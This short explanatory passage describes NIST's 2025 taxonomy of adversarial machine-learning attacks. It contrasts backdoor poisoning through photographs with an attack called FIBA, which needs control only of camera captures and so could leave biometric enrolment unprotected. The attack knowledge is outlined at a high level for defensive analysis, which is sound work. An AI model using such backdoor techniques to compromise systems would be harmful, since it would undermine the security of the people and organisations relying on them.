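The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks, as voluntary guidance in 2025. It treats backdoor poisoning as a separate class of attack and distinguishes poisoning data from poisoning a model. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the labels, the model or the inputs at the time of use. A physical backdoor planted through photographs requires control of both the training data and what the camera captures. FIBA requires control only of what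 the camera captures, so a company could follow the taxonomy's advice on poisoning and still leave its enrolment process unprotected.
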